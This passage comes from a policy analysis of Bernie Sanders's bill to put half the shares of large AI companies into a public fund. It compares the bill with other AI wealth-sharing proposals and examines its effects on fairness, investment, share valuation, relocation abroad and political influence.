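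RadicalxChange notes that Taiwan used a similar system for land from 1954 to 1977, with the government as the only possible buyer. The system suits land better than models because land can't be copied. A developer that sold its weights might keep a secret copy, and its engineers would still know how to build another model. RadicalxChange also concedes that the buyer willing to pay the most for a model may be the one who would exploit it most aggressively. It therefore suggests that a public trust own the models and license them only to operators that meet safety standards.

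| Plan | Main justification | Who pays, and on what | Who benefits | Public control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Collective knowledge and theft | Large AI companies, half their shares | People in the US | Half the votes, board seats |
| OpenAI's fund | Wealth moving from workers to owners | Partly AI companies, amount not set | US citizens | None specified |
| Anthropic's suggestions | Job losses and inequality | AI companies or investors, through taxes or stakes | Displaced workers or the public | Depends on the version |
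| Windfall Clause | Sharing extreme gains | Developers that sign, a share of huge profits | Humanity | None |
| AI Dividend | Everyone's data | Large companies, each word generated | US residents equally | None |
| Commons-rent tax | Use of shared data | Companies that profit from capable models, unexplained rent | National funds, ideally a global one | Auditors check the data |
| Partial common ownership | Society helped to create AI and bears its risks | Developers, a price they declare | A public fund | Forced sale, or a trust that owns the models |

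### Whether the reasons fit the payments

The bill's remedy is odd if its accusation of theft is right, because a novelist whose ten books trained a model would get the same payment as a newborn, about $1,030 a year. A Kenyan annotator or a British novelist would get nothing, although the bill's findings state that AI's wealth "must benefit humanity".

The choice of who pays does not match the accusation either. Nvidia, which makes chips, would owe half its shares for helping others train models. A robot maker that had copied no books could owe half its shares, and so could a developer that had licensed all its training data. A company with $199 million in sales would owe nothing, even if it had trained on pirated novels.

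A legal settlement over scraped photographs shows what closer matching would look like. Clearview AI built a face-recognition system from pictures on the web, and in 2025 a judge approved a deal that gives the people in the class action a 23 per cent stake in the company, as Bearer-Friend and Polcz note. They defend paying everybody by arguing that AI companies harmed society as a whole when they used people's conversations and faces as well as copyrighted work. This argument supports a broad payment better than the novelist's complaint does, but it doesn't explain why the payment should stop at the American border.

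Raghavan and Schneier give practical reasons for equal payment. Tracing contributions would be difficult and invasive, and paying people by the word would encourage them to produce "endless drivel". These are good reasons not to measure each person's contribution, though they don't show that the contributions were equal. Raghavan and Schneier would let each country charge for AI used within its borders, as it does with sales taxes. This settles who collects the money, but countries where people use little AI would receive little, however much of their writing was in the training data.

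The argument from inherited knowledge fits equal payments better, though it would still favour a worldwide fund. The libertarian analyst Tad DeHaven also objects that Norway and Alaska financed their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*). This objection is strong if the case for the fund depends on the public owning human knowledge the way Alaska owns its oil.

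Other reasons for sharing AI wealth don't depend on who made what:

- Need would direct the money to people who have little. If the $350 billion went only to the poorest fifth of Americans, each would get about $5,100.
- Displacement would direct it to people who lose work. If AI cost ten million people their jobs, each could receive $35,000 a year. But officials would have to decide whether AI was to blame, and the Congressional Research Service found no evidence of widespread job losses from AI as of July 2026.
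- Risk supports giving the public some control. If a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, people have a reason to want a say in its release whether or not they wrote anything it learned from. A regulator could provide that say without owning shares.
- Ordinary taxation needs only the usual case for public spending and a fair way to divide the cost.

The United States already taxes corporate profits at 21 per cent, regardless of who contributed to them. If an AI company made $100 of taxable profit and paid out everything left after tax, the government would get $21 in tax and Sanders's fund would get half of the remaining $79, for a public total of $60.50. People who think this is too much or too little can argue about investment and inequality without first deciding whether the accountant's 2014 post was stolen.

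These reasons also support equal payments to different degrees. A flat payment is a simple way to help people in need, because $1,030 matters far more to someone who earns $15,000 than to someone who earns $500,000. But it is a poor response to job displacement, since it would replace only a small part of a lost salary. Most people who support a national dividend would therefore do better to argue from need and ordinary taxation than from contribution.

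### What half the shares would do to investment

Critics of the bill argue that people would invest less in AI if the government took half of every successful company. Bearer-Friend and Polcz agree that investment would fall, but they think the profits from AI are probably large enough to withstand a new tax.

The size of the effect depends on where the money for a project comes from. Suppose the fund already owns half of a company worth $10 billion, and the company wants to raise $1 billion by selling shares to build a data centre. It must give the fund a free share for each one it sells. If the data centre is worth the $1 billion it cost, the company is now worth $11 billion. The new investors hold $1 billion of this, and the fund's free shares are worth another $1 billion, so the older shares have fallen from $10 billion to $9 billion. The data centre would have to be worth $2 billion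 for the older shares to keep their value.

If the company paid for the data centre from its profits, the fund would bear half the cost and receive half the gain, so a project worth building before the tax would still be worth building. The bill would therefore most harm young companies that need outside money. An investor who puts $10 billion into a company with a one in four chance of success needs a $40 billion return if it succeeds to break even. If the fund took half of the successful company without having paid for any of the failures, that company would have to be worth $80 billion for the investor to break even.

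The threshold would cause trouble too. A company worth $4 billion with $190 million in AI sales could lose half its value to the fund if those sales grew another 6 per cent, so its owners might prefer to turn customers away. A tax rate that rose gradually with sales would fix this, as would taking a smaller stake.

A one-time tax on existing companies is less harmful in theory, because it can't undo investments people have already made. But investors who had seen the government take half of every large AI company might expect it to do the same to the next successful industry.

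Some economists would start with other taxes. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood find that if AI displaces workers, taxes on consumption may become the main way to raise revenue. They see a stronger case for taxing AI systems themselves later, if those systems absorb a growing share of resources. Americans spend roughly $21 trillion a year on consumption, so a tax of less than 2 per cent on all of it would raise $350 billion. Someone who spent $20,000 a year would pay about $330 in tax and receive a dividend of $1,030. This tax would discourage investment much less than the Sanders bill, but it would not give the public any control of AI companies, and more of the cost would fall on people who had gained nothing from AI.

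### Moving abroad and putting a value on the shares

Analysts quoted by The Center Square expect the bill to drive AI companies abroad. Its drafters anticipated this, so an American developer that merged into a foreign company would generally still count as American if its old shareholders owned more than half of the new company, or if its managers stayed in the United States and it did a significant part of its business there. These rules would make it hard for OpenAI to avoid the bill by becoming a foreign company, but they would do little to stop founders from starting new AI companies in another country, such as Canada. A charge on sales to American customers, like the AI Dividend, would be harder to avoid by basing a company abroad.

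Taxing in shares makes valuation easier. If officials wanted half of a private company's value in cash, they would have to decide what the company was worth, and its owners would argue for a low figure. Taking half of the shares would give the government half of the company whatever it was worth. The Treasury would still need a value to calculate the 5 per cent payment, and for companies without a market price the bill would let it use an appraisal or the price in a recent deal.

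The $7 trillion estimate is more doubtful, because it relies on market prices that the law could change. If investors expected the commissioners to give up a lot of profit for other goals, the shares would fall and so would the dividend. The Congressional Research Service also warns that American share prices were historically high in August 2026, and that AI could follow the pattern of earlier investment booms that ended badly.

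Axios asks whether diluting existing shareholders would take money from the pensions of the ordinary Americans the bill is meant to help. The fund's $7 trillion comes to about $20,600 for each person in the country. Eight large companies with AI businesses make up more than 40 per cent of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so someone with $100,000 of retirement savings in an index fund has at least $40,000 in them. If these companies did nothing but AI, the tax would cost this saver about $20,000, roughly the same as one person's share of the fund, and only people with more invested would lose overall. The actual loss would be smaller, because much of these companies' business is not AI.

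### Who would influence whom

A government that owns half of an AI company may become less willing to regulate it. Leddy reports DeHaven's point that the government also buys from these companies, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them. Voters might become less willing to support regulation too. If a new safety rule lowered the value of AI companies by 10 per cent, it would cost a family of four about $400 a year in dividends. People at a RadicalxChange discussion similarly worried that citizens who earned money from AI would become less critical of it.

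Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want the public to own a stake in them as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. The Sanders bill would forbid using the fund to rescue AI companies, but a later Congress could repeal that rule if a company that paid everyone's dividend were about to fail.

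Reason (2026) raises nearly the opposite worry, arguing that if commissioners vote against a company's financial interests, the company can't be expected to stay profitable and the fund will fail. This is too strong, since a company can give up some profit and survive, and financial solvency is one of the commissioners' goals. Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept lower returns in exchange for giving the public a say, and note that many public pension funds already earn less than private ones because they balance several aims. But Sanders can't promise both the largest possible dividend and a commission that blocks profitable layoffs.

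The bill has some protection against political control. No more than four of the seven commissioners could belong to one party, the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and they could not work for an AI company for five years after leaving. However, a party that held the presidency and both houses would control every stage of the selection, because the president would have to choose commissioners from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House.

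Defenders of the bill can reply that influence doesn't depend on shares. A government that taxes profits already gains when AI companies do well, and the companies already spend money on elections. Bearer-Friend and Polcz add that an owner learns about a company's plans directly and can act before harm occurs, while a regulator often reacts afterwards. This is a good argument for having a public representative at the company but a weaker one for owning half of it, since Congress could require access and advance notice by law.

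### Support in Washington

The Sanders bill has made no visible progress. BillTrack50 (2026), a legislation tracker, lists Sanders as the only sponsor and the June 18 referral to the Senate Finance Committee as the last action. Roll Call considered the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

President Trump likes a milder version. In early June 2026 he said that giving the public a stake would "make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supported putting the shares into a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children. The Congressional Research Service noted that the White House had released no details as of July.

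Supporters of public co-ownership of AI disagree about whether it should be compulsory. Sanders wants a compulsory 50% stake with voting rights, because he thinks the companies took something from the public. Trump and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have discussed voluntary stakes, which wouldn't require anyone to accept that argument. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) therefore overstated the agreement when they wrote in August, in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, that public co-ownership "now commands bipartisan consensus". The two professors call the voluntary approach a form of corruption, because a company could donate shares in return for lighter regulation and the public might never learn the terms.

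A donation would require a willing company but perhaps no new tax law, so it could happen sooner than anything in the Sanders bill. It would probably also be much smaller. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion and gave the public 2 per cent of its shares, the gift would be worth about $59 per American, and a 5 per cent dividend would pay each person $2.94 a year.
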